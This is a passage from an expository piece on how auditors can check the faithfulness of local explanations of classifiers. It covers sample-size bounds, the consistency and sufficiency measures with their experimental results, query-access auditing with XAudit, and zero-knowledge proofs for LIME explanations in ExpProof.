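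Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove bounds in both directions. Let ε_1 be the permitted relative error in γ and ε_2 the permitted error in the final estimate. Ignoring logarithmic factors, an auditor can succeed with about

1/ε_2² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε_1²)

cases. In the other direction, for any auditing procedure there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases is at least roughly proportional to 1/λ. (The exact exponent of λ is slightly less than 1.) If the regions cover a tenth as much data, the auditor therefore needs about ten times as many cases.

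The auditor can catch a wrong rule only by seeing other inputs in its region. With 1,000 cases and regions that each cover 1% of the data, each explanation has about ten other cases to check it against. With regions that each cover a millionth of the data, almost every explanation has none. The hard part of the proof is showing that an auditor can't combine many weak hints from different regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this by constructing classifiers for which a few points in each region give no information about the quantity the auditor wants.

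The regions can be extremely small in practice, and an example with three spheres shows why. The data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii close to 1 and a third of the data on each. The classifier gives one label to the inner and outer spheres and the other label to the middle one. Take any input on the outer sphere and explain its label by a linear rule inside a ball. Either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data:

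| Features (d) | Largest share of the data that an accurate explanation can cover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,162,261,467 |

With 20 features, an accurate linear explanation covers less than one data point in a billion. Even if the auditor had a million cases, the chance that a given explanation covered at least one other case would be under 0.1%.

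The example is artificial, since the gaps between the spheres depend on d, and a rule based on distance from the centre would explain every decision perfectly. The lower bound on the number of cases also applies to boxes with a single label, while the sphere result applies to balls with linear rules, so we can't simply insert 3^(−19) into the first theorem. But if no region contains a second case, an auditor who knows nothing else about the classifier has nothing to compare the rules with.

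Later work supports the pessimistic conclusion for explanations like those of Anchors. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how many labelled examples are needed to estimate the average label in the neighbourhood of each input. An auditor needs this average to check how often a single-label rule is right. The number of examples depends on how large a set of inputs can be when none lies in another's neighbourhood. The set must also be one that the possible classifiers can label in every way, or one in which every input has a neighbour with the opposite label. Many small, separate regions allow large sets, and if there is no limit on their size, no number of examples is enough.

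### Explanations that repeat

Auditing is easier when many inputs share the same explanation. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures for this case:

- **Consistency** is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same decision.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that an input gets the same decision as x if the explanation given for x also applies to it, even if its own explanation is different. (Unlike the removal test of the same name, this involves no altered inputs.)

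Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency compares the photograph with others that received the same explanation. Sufficiency compares it with every photograph that contains a zebra, even those that received a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

To estimate either measure, the auditor takes each sampled input, finds the other sampled inputs to which its explanation applies, and records the share with the same decision. If there are none, the estimator records zero. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a mean squared error of at most ε takes no more than

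(number of different explanations) · (12/ε) · log(3/ε)

samples. This is the same obstacle as before in a different form. An auditor needs either regions that cover plenty of data or explanations that recur often.

They tested the estimator on decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true value was always 1. With 64 possible explanations, the estimate was accurate even for small samples. With 2,048, it took 4,300 samples just to reach 0.9. In another experiment, they explained a linear classifier of film reviews by highlighting words, with 1,000 reviews in each sample:

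| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Highlighting the whole review, as in the last row, has a true consistency and sufficiency of 1, because the same words always get the same decision. But no two reviews were identical, so the estimator had nothing to compare. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the explanations are wrong or that the auditor couldn't check them. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if no explanation ever repeats, two sets of explanations can look identical in every finite sample even though one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5.

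Consistency is hard to estimate for attribution scores because exact decimals seldom recur. SHAP has a true consistency of 1, because its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. Yet on six datasets, the estimates for unrounded SHAP scores were between 0.00 and 0.03. A user can conclude little about the individual scores even from the true value, since any other complete method with a fixed baseline would also have a consistency of 1.

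Coarsening the scores raises the estimates, but by very different amounts. On a dataset about people's incomes, the estimate was 0.11 with fine rounding, 0.95 with coarser rounding, 0.68 with only the signs and 0.15 with only the ranking. On a chess dataset, the coarser rounding gave 0.00 and the signs gave 0.33. An auditor should therefore choose the rounding before seeing the results, preferably matching the precision the provider shows to users.

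More accurate explanations can also be harder for an auditor to check. For one person in the income data, Dasgupta and colleagues used Anchors to generate a loose rule and a strict one. The loose rule applied to 7,438 people in the test data and was right for 95% of them. The strict rule was right for 98% but applied to only 1,690. Anchors gave exactly the loose rule as the explanation for 2,364 people, but exactly the strict rule for only 53.

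An audit's result may not hold for a different group of people. In one split of the income data, the first group contained about three quarters of the low earners and the second about three quarters of the high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first group (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885).

### What fuller access would change

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy in typical high-dimensional settings, and that a third party with more access must audit them. They leave open what kind of access the third party needs.

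An auditor who could query the model with inputs of their choice would avoid most of the difficulty, because they could generate inputs inside a tiny region instead of waiting for a second applicant to fall there. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 random inputs from the region are enough to estimate a rule's error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is.

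These inputs have to be realistic because the local loss counts errors on real data, so the auditor needs data as well as access to the model. Bressan and colleagues show that even someone who knows the whole classifier may be unable to learn the neighbourhood averages from any fixed number of examples, since the averages also depend on how common different inputs are. A rule that says "everyone with an income above 40 gets a loan" may have exceptions, and we can't learn from the model alone whether they affect one applicant in ten or one in a million.

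An auditor with query access can answer some questions without explanations. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier's decisions depend on a particular feature, such as a postcode. The auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature and check whether the decisions differ. If they differ for 1% of all such pairs, 299 pairs are enough to find one with 95% probability.

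Explanations can reduce this number sharply. For a linear classifier, Yadav and colleagues show that a single counterfactual explanation, the nearest input with a different decision, is enough. The step from the original input to the counterfactual is parallel to the classifier's weights, so the feature changes exactly when its weight isn't zero. In the worst case, anchors may not help. These results assume that the provider answers honestly. A dishonest provider could return another input that has the same postcode but gets a different decision, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the postcode doesn't matter.

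Cryptography can prevent some of this dishonesty without revealing the model. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the provider publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. For each decision, the provider then supplies a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant verify, without seeing the weights, that the explanation was computed from the committed model by the agreed procedure. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that determine LIME's variants of the input, so the provider can't choose convenient ones. For neural networks with two layers of 16 units, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. Much larger models would presumably take longer.

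The proof guarantees that the provider computed LIME's scores correctly, but those scores can still be unfaithful. In the earlier lending example, a LIME surrogate based on income would pass the check even though the classifier used only ethnicity. The proof also doesn't prevent a provider from training the model from the start to make biased decisions with harmless-looking explanations. To detect either problem, an auditor would have to change the applicant's ethnicity in the input and see whether the committed model's decision changes.
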